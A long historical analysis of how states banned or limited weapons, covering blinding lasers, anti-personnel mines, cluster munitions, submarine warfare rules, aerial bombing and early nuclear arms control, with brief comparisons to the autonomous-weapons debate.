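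Finally, no army had come to depend on the weapon. It is less certain that no one had used it before states banned it, though supporters of the ban often say so. Britain had put a laser on warships in the early 1980s to dazzle pilots, and the United States sent two types of prototype to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. The ICRC believed that an American soldier in that war was one of the first victims of a blinding laser. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reports that the soldier was looking through a rangefinder when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him.

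The timing was fortunate. In 1986 most governments thought the weapon too remote to bother with. By 1995 they could see that it was coming, but the American contract still covered only 20 rifles. A few years later the US Army might have had trained units and a production line to defend against a ban.

### The dispute over the precedent

Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite the laser protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before they deploy it. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic made this case in the 2015 memorandum. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied the same month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She agrees that the laser ban is by far the most successful ban on a new weapon, but argues that it succeeded because of features that autonomous weapons lack.

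Crootof tests blinding lasers and autonomous weapons against a list of traits that successful bans have shared. In her account, governments knew exactly what they were giving up when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. The lasers had one well-understood effect, and armies had other ways to achieve it. Autonomous weapons can do things that no substitute can, such as react faster than a person or operate where a person would die. Some are already in service, and governments have not agreed on what separates these from the "fully" autonomous weapons that campaigners want to ban. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether a weapon had chosen its own target. Crootof therefore expects states to be more willing to regulate autonomous weapons than to ban them.

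The memorandum had already conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons might, and argued that this difference makes a preventive ban more urgent. Crootof objects that it never considers how the difference affects governments' willingness to give the weapons up. The objection is sound, because the power that makes people want to ban autonomous weapons also gives armed forces a reason to refuse.

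Human Rights Watch is more persuasive on the fear that a ban would spread to useful technology. Governments had the same fear about lasers in 1995, but armies have since continued to develop laser-guided weapons, and laser eye surgery has become routine. This shows that states can outlaw one use of a technology and keep the rest if they can agree where the prohibited part begins. The negotiators in Vienna had a usable boundary in permanent blindness. Crootof's scepticism has held up so far, because in November 2026 the same convention failed to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, as Løvold reported.

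### Thirty years of lasers

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, and 109 countries had joined by 2018, according to Montalvan's *China -outlaws of the sea* (2023). Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had violated it and that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. The protocol has no inspectors. Austria proposed requiring parties to consult each other about compliance, but the conference ran out of time to consider it. The record of compliance therefore depends on the lack of known victims. That is fairly strong evidence against widespread use, since blinded soldiers would be hard to hide, but we can infer little from it about what laboratories have built.

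Several governments have accused others of pointing lasers at their crews. TWZ's *German Surveillance Plane Targeted By Chinese Warship’s Laser In Red Sea* (2025) lists several complaints against China. In 2018 the Pentagon said a military-grade laser had caused minor injuries to two American pilots flying from Djibouti. The United States, Australia and the Philippines made further accusations between 2020 and 2023. The Philippine coast guard said a Chinese vessel's laser had blinded crew members (Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023)). Germany summoned China's ambassador in July 2025 after a laser from a Chinese warship forced a surveillance aircraft to abandon its mission. It was not immediately clear whether that laser was a weapon or part of a guidance system, according to Naharnet's *Berlin says China targeted German plane with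 laser over Red Sea*. That November, Britain accused the Russian spy ship Yantar of pointing lasers at British pilots (Reuters' *UK says 'military options' ready as Russian ship points lasers* (2025)).

These incidents are dangerous but weak evidence that the ban is failing. None of the governments was at war with the state it accused. Austria had proposed that the protocol also apply in peacetime, but the negotiators agreed to cover armed conflicts, including civil wars. TWZ instead cites a code of conduct for naval encounters that specifically addresses harmful lasers.

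Militaries are buying far more powerful lasers to shoot down drones. South Korea began deploying one in December 2024 that costs about $1.45 a shot, and Britain and Israel have tested others. The Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* (2025) concludes that the 1995 ban on blinding lasers is very unlikely to cover these weapons, because they are designed to destroy aircraft, although their operators must still take precautions to protect people's sight. In August 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down three drug-cartel drones near the Mexican border (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). Days later the US Navy's top officer ordered faster delivery of high-energy lasers to the fleet (Ceder, 2026, *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*). These governments would have come under heavy pressure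 to abandon the 1995 ban if it had covered all laser weapons.

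## Landmines, cluster munitions and the move to a new forum

The conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 had met mainly to deal with landmines. When it closed in May 1996, it had tightened the CCW's rules on mines but not banned them. Governments that wanted a ban then negotiated one outside the CCW, and a decade later another group did the same for cluster munitions. Both groups acted without the largest military powers and replaced rules on careful use with a ban on nearly the whole class of weapon.

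### Why the 1980 rules on mines failed

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them or pulls a tripwire. Armies lay them to slow attacks, guard positions and stop enemy soldiers from removing anti-tank mines. The 1980 CCW protocol limited the use of mines near towns. It also required armies that scattered mines from aircraft or artillery either to record where the mines fell or to use mines that became harmless once they had served their purpose.

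The protocol had large gaps. It did not apply in civil wars, where soldiers and rebels laid many of the mines. It did not restrict sales, and it allowed plastic mines with so little metal that detectors could hardly find them. Compliance was poor too. Pakistan's delegate told the 1996 conference that reckless mine-laying had been at its worst after the protocol took effect, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996).

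Clearance teams could not keep up with the laying of new mines. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996) reports that a mine that cost $3 to buy cost between $200 and $1,000 to remove. United Nations teams removed about 85,000 mines in 1994, while armies and armed groups laid between 2 and 5 million. The UN projected that, at that pace, clearing the mines already in the ground would take 1,100 years and $33 billion.

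### Changing the military argument

In 1992 six organisations from the United States, France, Germany and Britain founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). Several fitted artificial limbs, treated the wounded or cleared minefields, so they often had better information than governments. "We knew more than they did," Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch recalled at a Harvard conference summarised in *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Levine-Spound and Osman, 2018).

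Much of the early evidence came from field hospitals, where ICRC surgeons had seen mine injuries rise. Human rights groups published similar findings from the countries they worked in. The US State Department estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. Estimates of the number of uncleared mines were rougher, with the State Department putting it at 84 million and the UN at 110 million. The projection that clearing them would take 1,100 years assumed that the work would never speed up, but by 2018, Goose said, 30 countries had cleared all their mines. The case for a ban did not depend on the exact totals, because people were plainly laying mines much faster than anyone could remove them.

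Campaigners used this evidence to change what each side had to prove. In *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, a course for students of disarmament, Petrova (2025) explains that governments that wanted to keep mines had previously needed only to say the weapons were useful, but now had to show they were indispensable.

In January 1994 the ICRC brought together military experts from several governments, who agreed unanimously that mines were a legitimate weapon with no good alternative. They said that their own forces used mines responsibly and that irregular fighters in civil wars had caused the crisis. But they offered little evidence, and the ICRC could find no systematic study by any armed force of whether anti-personnel mines had worked in battle. The ICRC called for a total ban in February, then commissioned a study from Brigadier Patrick Blagden, a former British Army combat engineer who had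 advised the UN on mine clearance.

Blagden examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. At best they gave a small tactical advantage under demanding conditions. They were also a considerable burden on the army that laid them, because its soldiers had to mark, watch and maintain the minefield and could not easily move through it. Blagden found few cases in which any army, rich or poor, had followed the law or its own manuals on mines. Fences, other obstacles, better observation and direct fire could serve much of the same purpose. Serving and retired officers from eight countries unanimously endorsed the study's conclusions in February 1996, though only in a personal capacity.

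The study has obvious limits. The ICRC had already called for a ban when it commissioned the work, and Blagden had no access to classified records. Most weapons would also fail the test of whether they decided a war, and an officer who lays mines to hold up an attack for two hours does not expect them to do that. The findings on misuse did more damage to the case for regulation, because the 1980 protocol assumed that disciplined armies would record, mark and fence their minefields, and Blagden found that they rarely managed to in battle.

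People still disagree about whether anti-personnel mines are militarily useful. The ICRC's *Measured in decades* (2026) points out that coalition forces in 2003 took only hours to break through extensive minefields around Baghdad, but the mines went on injuring civilians for years. Tollefsen and Evans, two ICRC officials, argue in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that newer technology has made the mines even less relevant. But Russian minefields have obstructed Ukrainian operations, and some military analysts have called them particularly effective. It is hard to say how much of that effect comes from anti-personnel mines, since Russia has also laid anti-vehicle mines, which no treaty bans.

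### Smart mines and dumb mines

In 1993, at the campaigners' urging, France asked for a conference to review the 1980 rules. The conference adopted an amended protocol on 3 May 1996, which applies to civil wars as well as wars between states. The protocol forbids anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find, and requires each mine to give a signal at least as strong as that of 8 grams of iron. It also forbids states to transfer any mine they are not allowed to use.

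The main change separated "dumb" mines, which can stay dangerous for decades, from "smart" mines, which destroy or disable themselves. An army may lay dumb mines only inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers watch. Before leaving, it must clear them or hand the area to another state that accepts that duty. Anywhere else it must use smart mines. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) allows no more than 10 percent of smart mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. An army that laid 10,000 smart mines could therefore leave up to 1,000 in the ground after 30 days and up to ten still working after 120.

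| | 1980 protocol | 1996 amendment | 1997 Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil wars | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Undetectable anti-personnel mines | Allowed | Use banned, with a delay of up to nine years | Banned |
| Anti-personnel mines laid by hand | Allowed, with precautions near civilians | Allowed if fenced and watched, or if smart | Banned |
| Anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance | Allowed if recorded or self-neutralising | Allowed if smart and recorded | Banned |
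| Possession of anti-personnel mines | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

The exceptions weakened the amendment further. An army that loses a minefield to an enemy attack no longer has to fence or clear it, although retreating armies are among those most likely to leave mines behind. Governments could wait up to nine years after the protocol took effect before applying the standards to mines they already owned. Switzerland's delegate calculated that some of the rules would not apply for 11 or 12 years. The protocol also has no means of verification.

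At the closing meeting on 3 May, Mexico's delegate objected that the new standards would get rid of cheap mines and encourage states to buy expensive ones. India's delegate said they would legitimise smart mines in civil wars. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said in a message to the meeting that "no mechanism, no contraption, could legitimize a weapon" that caused such random suffering. The ICRC had reached a similar conclusion in its study on practical grounds, because self-destructing mines were unlikely to reduce civilian casualties much.

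Other delegates defended the result. Switzerland accepted it because weak rules for everyone seemed better than none. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States took part in adopting the amended protocol, and some of them changed their practices as a result. Pakistan said it had frozen a programme to make mines that would not meet the new standard and had ordered an end to producing undetectable ones. China suspended exports of anti-personnel mines that did not meet the standard. A treaty that these governments refused to join could not have required either step.

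The consensus rule was only part of the problem for supporters of a ban. The conference's Swedish president, Johan Molander, said that a growing number of states wanted a ban but that a majority probably did not. If he was right, the campaign would have lost even under majority voting, so it needed different participants as well as a different voting rule.

### The Ottawa process

At the closing meeting, Canada's delegate invited governments and organisations that supported a ban to a conference in Ottawa. More than 50 states attended that October. At the end of the conference, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a finished treaty, which surprised many of them. Austria agreed to write the first draft.

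Canada found a way to keep opponents of a ban from controlling the talks. *Walking Together or Divided Agenda?* (Brem and Rutherford 2001) describes how the organisers circulated a declaration supporting a ban before each main conference. Governments that endorsed it could participate fully, and the rest could only observe. John English, an adviser to Axworthy, called this "self-selection". In the final negotiations, participants could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus. These rules let governments debate how the ban should work without giving any one of them the power to block it.

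Campaigners and friendly governments then held meetings around the world to recruit more states. A meeting in Vienna drew 111 countries in February 1997, and one in Bonn drew 130 in April. In May, 42 African countries met in South Africa and agreed to seek a continent free of landmines. This changed the balance that Molander had described. Only 57 states had joined the CCW by May 1996, and some of the worst-affected countries were not among them. Angola estimated that it had 15 to 20 million mines and lost 7 to 10 people a day to them. It could only observe the CCW conference, but under the Ottawa rules it had the same vote as a mine producer.

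The final negotiations opened in Oslo in September 1997 and drew unusual press attention, coming soon after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines. Norway gave the ICBL a seat in the negotiations. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, but it had no veto and did not sign the treaty the others adopted. China, India and Russia stayed away. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation.

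The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, develop, produce, acquire, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. Each party must destroy its stockpile within four years and clear its minefields within ten, though it can ask for more time for clearance. The treaty covers homemade mines that a victim sets off but allows mines that a soldier detonates by remote control, because a person then decides when to fire. It also allows anti-vehicle mines, including those with devices that explode if someone tampers with the mine. Petrova calls this the one concession to military needs.

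No inspectors enforce the treaty. Parties report on themselves each year, and since 1999 campaigners have published the annual *Landmine Monitor*, which lists states that lay or make mines. This is weaker than the inspections for chemical weapons. Mines are easier to monitor once laid, because they eventually injure someone or are found, but secret stockpiles are much harder for outsiders to find.

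The negotiators treated the two agreements as compatible. In the Mine Ban Treaty's preamble, in the copy published as *Convention of the Prohibition of the Use Stockpiling Production and Transfer* (2018), they welcomed the 1996 amendment and urged states to ratify it. Governments unwilling to give up mines could still accept the weaker rules.

### Cluster munitions and the Oslo process

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that releases dozens or hundreds of bomblets over an area up to the size of a football field. Armies value these weapons against airfields, columns of vehicles and spread-out troops. Governments discussed them in the 1970s without result, and campaigners set them aside in the early 1990s to concentrate on mines. The issue returned after the United States, Britain and the Netherlands used them in Kosovo in 1999.

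The CCW's members responded in 2003 with a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, but it did not restrict the use of cluster munitions. In the summer of 2006 Israel used them heavily in southern Lebanon. That autumn 30 states asked for a mandate to negotiate a CCW protocol on cluster munitions, but the members could not agree to one. Norway immediately announced that it would hold talks outside the CCW.

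The Oslo process began in February 2007 and followed the Ottawa model. According to the ICRC, it was open to all states that committed to adopting a treaty urgently. After further conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, more than 100 states took part in the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008.

Petrova thinks the campaign against cluster munitions faced a harder task than the one against landmines. Armies valued cluster munitions more, the weapons had injured fewer people, and fewer governments led the effort. Some countries that had strongly supported the mine ban, including Britain, France, Australia and the Netherlands, opposed a full ban on cluster munitions. They wanted to outlaw only old models whose bomblets often failed to explode.

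Their position depended on the claim that newer bomblets were reliable. Israel had used a modern type in Lebanon, the M85, which is designed to destroy itself if it does not explode on impact and supposedly failed only 1 or 2 percent of the time. In 2007 three specialists, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern, published a study of the unexploded M85s left on the ground, which showed that the real failure rate was close to 10 percent. Negotiators had accepted self-destruct devices as the answer for mines in 1996, but after this study it was much harder to argue that such devices made cluster munitions safe.

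### What the definition leaves out

The Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids parties to use, develop, make, acquire, keep or transfer cluster munitions. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2011) reproduces the treaty's definition, which covers conventional weapons that release explosive bomblets weighing less than 20 kilograms each. The definition excludes weapons that release only flares, smoke or chaff (strips that confuse radar), weapons made solely for air defence, and weapons that produce electrical or electronic effects.

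The most disputed exclusion is for weapons that release a few bomblets, each of which looks for its own target. To qualify, a weapon must meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten bomblets in each munition | Wide scatter, and many duds |
| Each bomblet weighs more than 4 kilograms | Large numbers of small, easily overlooked bomblets |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target | Explosions across a whole area |
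| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Duds |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Duds whose self-destruction fails |

The 2008 convention bans a shell with nine heavy bomblets that cannot detect a target, and it also bans one with 40 guided bomblets. Under the 1996 mine protocol, self-destruction and self-deactivation were enough to make a mine acceptable outside a fenced area. The 2008 convention requires both features, and the weapon must also meet the conditions on number, weight and targeting.

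The negotiators had in mind sensor-fused weapons, which use infrared and other sensors to find vehicles. Germany, France and Sweden had artillery shells of this kind that release two bomblets each, so they had a clear interest in the exclusion. The American CBU-97, a sensor-fused bomb that carries many more bomblets, falls under the ban. The exclusion can fairly be called a carve-out for certain armies' equipment, but it is narrow, and an expert can check most of its conditions by examining the weapon. A limit based on failure rates would have depended on manufacturers' tests, and experience with the M85 had shown that such tests were a poor guide to performance in war.

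### How Britain changed sides

Britain dropped cluster munitions on Kosovo in 1999 and used them in Iraq in 2003. It joined the Oslo process but resisted a comprehensive ban until the end of the negotiations. It then accepted the treaty, ratified it on 4 May 2010 and gave up every cluster munition it owned, including recently acquired models.

Petrova attributes the change to what political scientists call rhetorical entrapment, in which a government's public commitments leave it unable to defend its policy. The states that met in Oslo had promised a treaty against cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording let Britain argue that its newer weapons did no such harm, but also required it to prove this, and the evidence from Lebanon suggested otherwise. Because Britain had accepted the humanitarian purpose of the talks, it could not easily defend the weapons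 by arguing that they were useful.

Embarrassment alone probably would not have been enough. Britain could have walked out, and the United States, which had made no such promise, never joined the process. The convention also made it easier for American allies to join, because Article 21 lets parties take part in military operations with countries outside the treaty that may use cluster munitions. Campaigners criticised this clause, but without it a British officer serving alongside American forces might have risked breaking the law.

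### The rival protocol

Meanwhile, at the end of 2007, the CCW's members had decided to negotiate their own cluster munitions agreement. Many governments saw the two efforts as complementary, because the CCW included major powers that had stayed out of the Oslo process. Nearly seven weeks of talks in 2008 produced no agreement, and the negotiations continued for three more years. The 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but let states keep many newer ones.

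Docherty and colleagues list the defeat of this "weak" protocol among the campaign's achievements. The consensus rule, which had protected the major powers from a landmine ban in 1996, allowed supporters of the 2008 convention to block the weaker text in 2011 by refusing to agree.

Blocking the draft protocol on cluster munitions meant giving up some limits on countries with very large stockpiles, which the convention banning these weapons could not impose. Opponents feared that the protocol would give newer cluster munitions a legal approval they had never had and offer governments a respectable alternative to the ban. Timing helps explain why campaigners tolerated a weak protocol on mines but not on cluster munitions. The mine protocol came before the mine ban and improved on the rules then in force, whereas the cluster munitions protocol would have followed a stronger treaty.

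### A stronger text with fewer powerful parties

By September 2024, 164 states had joined the Mine Ban Treaty and 112 the Convention on Cluster Munitions, though a few have since left. Campaigners had won these bans by moving the negotiations to a new forum, but the countries best able to ignore them, China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, belong to neither treaty.

The parties nonetheless gave up a great deal. Parties to the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed 99 percent of the stocks they declared, a total of 1.48 million munitions holding 178.5 million bomblets. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. By 2023 the *Landmine Monitor* listed 12 producers, of which only India, Iran, Myanmar, Pakistan and Russia were believed to be actively making them. There has been less progress in ending the production of cluster munitions. Eighteen countries have stopped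 making them, but 16 continue, all of them outside the treaty.

A partial ban works better for mines than it would for many weapons. Mines mostly injure people in the country where they lie, often long after the war, so a government that stops laying them at home protects its own citizens whatever its neighbours do. Restraint over poison gas in the Second World War, by contrast, depended on each side expecting the other to hold back. Reciprocity matters more when a country fears invasion, because it may want mines on its border while the likely invader remains free to use them.

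### Whether the states outside changed their conduct

Campaigners expected the treaties to influence governments that refused to sign. Jody Williams, who coordinated the ICBL, argued that supporters should establish the rule first and bring in reluctant states later. The best evidence that the treaties influenced non-signatories is the conduct of the United States. After 1997 it neither used nor exported anti-personnel mines, apart from a single mine in Afghanistan, until it decided in November 2024 to send some to Ukraine. As of 2024, its only use of cluster munitions since 2003 had been in an unacknowledged attack in Yemen in 2009. Estonia, Finland, Poland and Romania, which had not joined the cluster munitions treaty, promised not to use the weapons outside their own territory.

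Campaigners also pressured companies. By 2018, 48 financial institutions had comprehensive policies against investing in makers of cluster munitions, and several manufacturers had stopped production as it became more expensive and more politically damaging.

It is difficult to credit the treaties with all of this restraint, because some of it came before them. The United States suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in October 1992, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty, and the worldwide halt in transfers also dates from the mid-1990s. The campaign and governments' own early measures must therefore explain how the restraint began, though the treaty may have helped to sustain it.

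A sceptic can also object that the states outside the treaties gave up little. For most of the period the United States was fighting insurgents, against whom minefields and weapons designed for tank columns were of limited use, and it had precise alternatives. When Ukraine needed mines and cluster munitions against a large conventional army, the United States supplied both. Russia, also fighting a large conventional army, laid mines on a huge scale. Petrova acknowledges that the stigma affected other military powers less than it did the United States, and that campaigners have little reach in countries that are not democracies.

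The American decisions on Ukraine also offer some evidence against the sceptic. The government approved the transfer of cluster munitions in 2023 after more than a year, and defended it as an exception forced by a shortage of other shells. In 2024 it stressed that the mines it was sending would disable themselves. Governments do not usually have to justify sending artillery in this way. The stigma made both weapons politically harder for Washington to send, but it did not outweigh a strong military need.

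## Weapons that states would not give up

Many governments gave up mines and cluster munitions, but the leading powers would not give up submarines or nuclear weapons. They discussed abolishing each, failed to agree, and settled for limits. The limits on submarines broke down within weeks of the start of the Second World War. Several limits on nuclear weapons have lasted for half a century or more, but the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

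### Britain's offer to scrap its submarines

The law of the sea had rules for attacking merchant ships before submarines existed. A warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship, and could sink one only after seeing to the crew's safety. Submarines were badly suited to these rules because they relied on surprise, were easy to sink once they surfaced, and had no room for another ship's crew.

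German submarines mostly followed these rules in the first months of the First World War, but Britain made that harder by arming merchant ships, which it had begun doing in 1913. It told their captains to fire on any submarine clearly chasing them, while assuring the United States that the ships would never shoot first. In February 1915 Germany responded to the British blockade by declaring that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them, which Germany accepted but Britain refused. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, and in January 1917 Germany dropped its remaining limits on submarine attacks.

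Russia proposed a ban on submarines at The Hague in 1899, when most delegates thought of them as short-range boats for guarding coasts, and the conference voted it down. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain called for their "total and final abolition", according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Lord Lee, who headed the British Admiralty, offered to scrap Britain's entire submarine fleet, the largest in the world at 80,000 tons, if the other powers scrapped theirs.

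France, Italy, Japan and the United States refused to abolish submarines. Douglas, in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, shows how closely each country's position followed its naval interests. Britain had the strongest surface fleet and lived on seaborne trade, so it had the most to gain from abolition, as an American captain pointed out in a memorandum. The United States had favoured abolition at the Paris peace conference three years earlier, but by 1921 its planners regarded Japan as the most likely enemy and wanted submarines to defend American islands in the Pacific. France wanted a cheap weapon to make up for the battleships it was agreeing not to build. Its delegate, Albert Sarraut, said that the war gave reason to condemn Germany but not the submarine. Military powers later defended landmines in much the same way, by blaming irresponsible users.

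The conference could not even agree to cap submarine numbers. The Americans suggested that France keep its existing 31,500 tons, but France insisted on 90,000. Britain then refused any limit on the ships it would need to hunt submarines.

The remaining option was to regulate how submarines were used. Elihu Root, a former US secretary of state, drafted rules under which a submarine that could not follow the traditional procedure had to let a merchant ship go. Anyone who broke the rules could be tried as if for piracy, even if they had acted under orders. The rules went into the 1922 treaty on gas, which never took effect because France did not ratify it.

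Governments went against the public mood when they turned from abolishing the submarine to regulating it. Root told an American naval officer that the text was meant to "meet public opinion" about German conduct in the war. Days after the conference, Admiral William Pratt of the US Navy wrote that the treaty "is made to be broken". One critic quoted by Douglas thought the treaty did harm because it made the submarine an ordinary warship and so "took from it the stigma of being a murderous and foul weapon".

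### Rules that submarine crews could not follow

The powers discussed submarines again in London in 1930. Papers Past's *Submarine Thorny Problem at Naval Conference* reported that the United States had changed sides again and joined Britain in favour of abolition, while France and Japan wanted to keep submarines under strict rules. Within days it was becoming obvious that abolition would fail, according to press reports reprinted in theleansubmariner's *1930* (2022).

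This time the rules became law, through Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty, which required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. When the rest of the treaty expired in 1936, governments kept this article in force through a separate protocol. According to Hansard (1935), the record of Britain's Parliament, Germany had said in 1935 that it would accept the rules whether or not others did. By July 1938 the protocol had 11 signatories and 37 further parties, according to Hansard (1938).

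On the day Britain declared war in September 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the rules. Britain again armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made them part of the navy's warning system. On 1 October, according to the Nuremberg judgment reproduced by the history website PHDN, Britain announced that it had ordered the merchant ships to ram submarines if possible. By 17 October Germany had ordered its submarine crews to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning.

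The United States dropped the rules on submarine warfare even faster. In 1921 its delegation told the Washington conference that the American people would bring down any government that tried unlimited submarine warfare. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered it against Japan. Many American submarine commanders had trained in the belief that they would be liable for sinking merchant ships without warning, according to *Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup, 2010), a review of a history of the decision.

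The sinking of the troopship *Laconia* in September 1942 shows how hard rescue had become. The German submarine that sank it discovered that it had been carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners of war. The submarine's captain radioed for help without using code and promised not to attack any ship that came. Other submarines joined the rescue and towed lifeboats towards Africa. An American aircraft then bombed one of the submarines, even though the submarine was displaying a white flag with a red cross. In response, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, forbade crews to rescue survivors.

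The Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the 1936 protocol by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships inside declared zones and by forbidding rescue. The judges held that a commander who could not rescue a crew had to let the ship pass. But they did not base his sentence on these breaches, because Britain had ordered its forces to sink all ships at night in the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare throughout the Pacific war (PHDN).

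The wording was part of the problem. In 1922 the Italian delegate asked for a definition of a merchant ship, and Root replied that everybody knew what one was. Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, argue that by 1939 the term no longer fitted ships that sailed in convoys, carried guns and reported enemy positions. Clearer wording might have settled which ships were protected, but submarines would have been just as vulnerable when they surfaced.

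Scharre and Lamberth think that only a complete ban could have given navies a limit as clear as "no gas". They also mention an intermediate rule, allowing submarines to attack only warships, that might have been easier to follow than Article 22. Neither would have been secure, because the Treaty of Versailles had banned German submarines, yet Germany was launching new ones by 1935. The protocol survived the war, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists it as still in force, with 53 parties.

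### Bombing and rules of degree

The attempt to protect cities from bombing failed in a similar way. Rules drafted at The Hague in 1923 would have barred aircrews from attacking a military target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front line, aircrews could still have bombed a town if the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Governments never adopted these rules. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany agreed to an American appeal to spare civilians and undefended cities, but Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended.

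Restraint lasted longer between Germany and Britain, and each step away from it looked small. In May 1940, German aircraft killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain then began bombing oil plants and railways inside Germany, but its crews could not bomb accurately enough to avoid hitting the surrounding towns. By the time German aircraft bombed London by mistake that August, both air forces were attacking targets among civilians.

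Scharre and Lamberth quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that the strongest limits in war are "qualitative and not a matter of degree". The ban on gas was a limit of that kind, unlike the rules on bombing. Gas was also easier to control because governments could keep it in central stores, whereas a bomber crew that lost its way could end a policy of restraint in one night.

### The Baruch Plan

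In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to abolish them to a United Nations commission. An international authority would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Once the system was running, the United States would give up its bombs. No country could veto punishment for cheating. Within days the Soviet Union proposed instead that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons within three months, with arrangements for control to follow.

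Each proposal put the greater risk on the other side. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the United States was still armed. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet programme, which tested its first bomb in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations of the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing hostility between the powers, reluctance to give up sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The two accounts are compatible, since even a fairer timetable would have required a very secretive state to admit foreign inspectors. The shock of the bomb, Zaidi and Dafoe point out, made leaders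 take such radical ideas seriously for a few years, but the chance had passed by about 1951.

Governments went on endorsing disarmament in principle, but what they agreed on was a series of limits:

| Measure | What it limits or limited | What it left alone | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | In force |
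| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons stationed in space | Missiles that pass through space | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | The arsenals of five states | In force |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed | Submarines armed with missiles | In force |
| SALT I, 1972 | New launchers for long-range missiles | Bombers, and the number of warheads on each missile | Expired |
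| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles | The missiles themselves | US withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles launched from ships and aircraft | US withdrew in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | Long-range weapons, with cuts | Short-range weapons | Expired |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear tests | Existing weapons | Never took effect |
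| New START, 2010 | Long-range weapons, with further cuts | Short-range weapons | Expired in February 2026 |

### Protest and the test ban

Mass protest against the bomb grew out of nuclear testing. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific scattered radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. Tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, wanted the country to give up its bombs whatever others did. The main American group, SANE, focused at first on stopping tests. Testing was an easier target than the weapons because it harmed people in peacetime, with fallout turning up in milk and in children's teeth.

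Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. The talks were stuck on verification. Each side could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but it could mistake a small underground test for an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. In the summer of 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments set underground tests aside and quickly agreed to ban all others.

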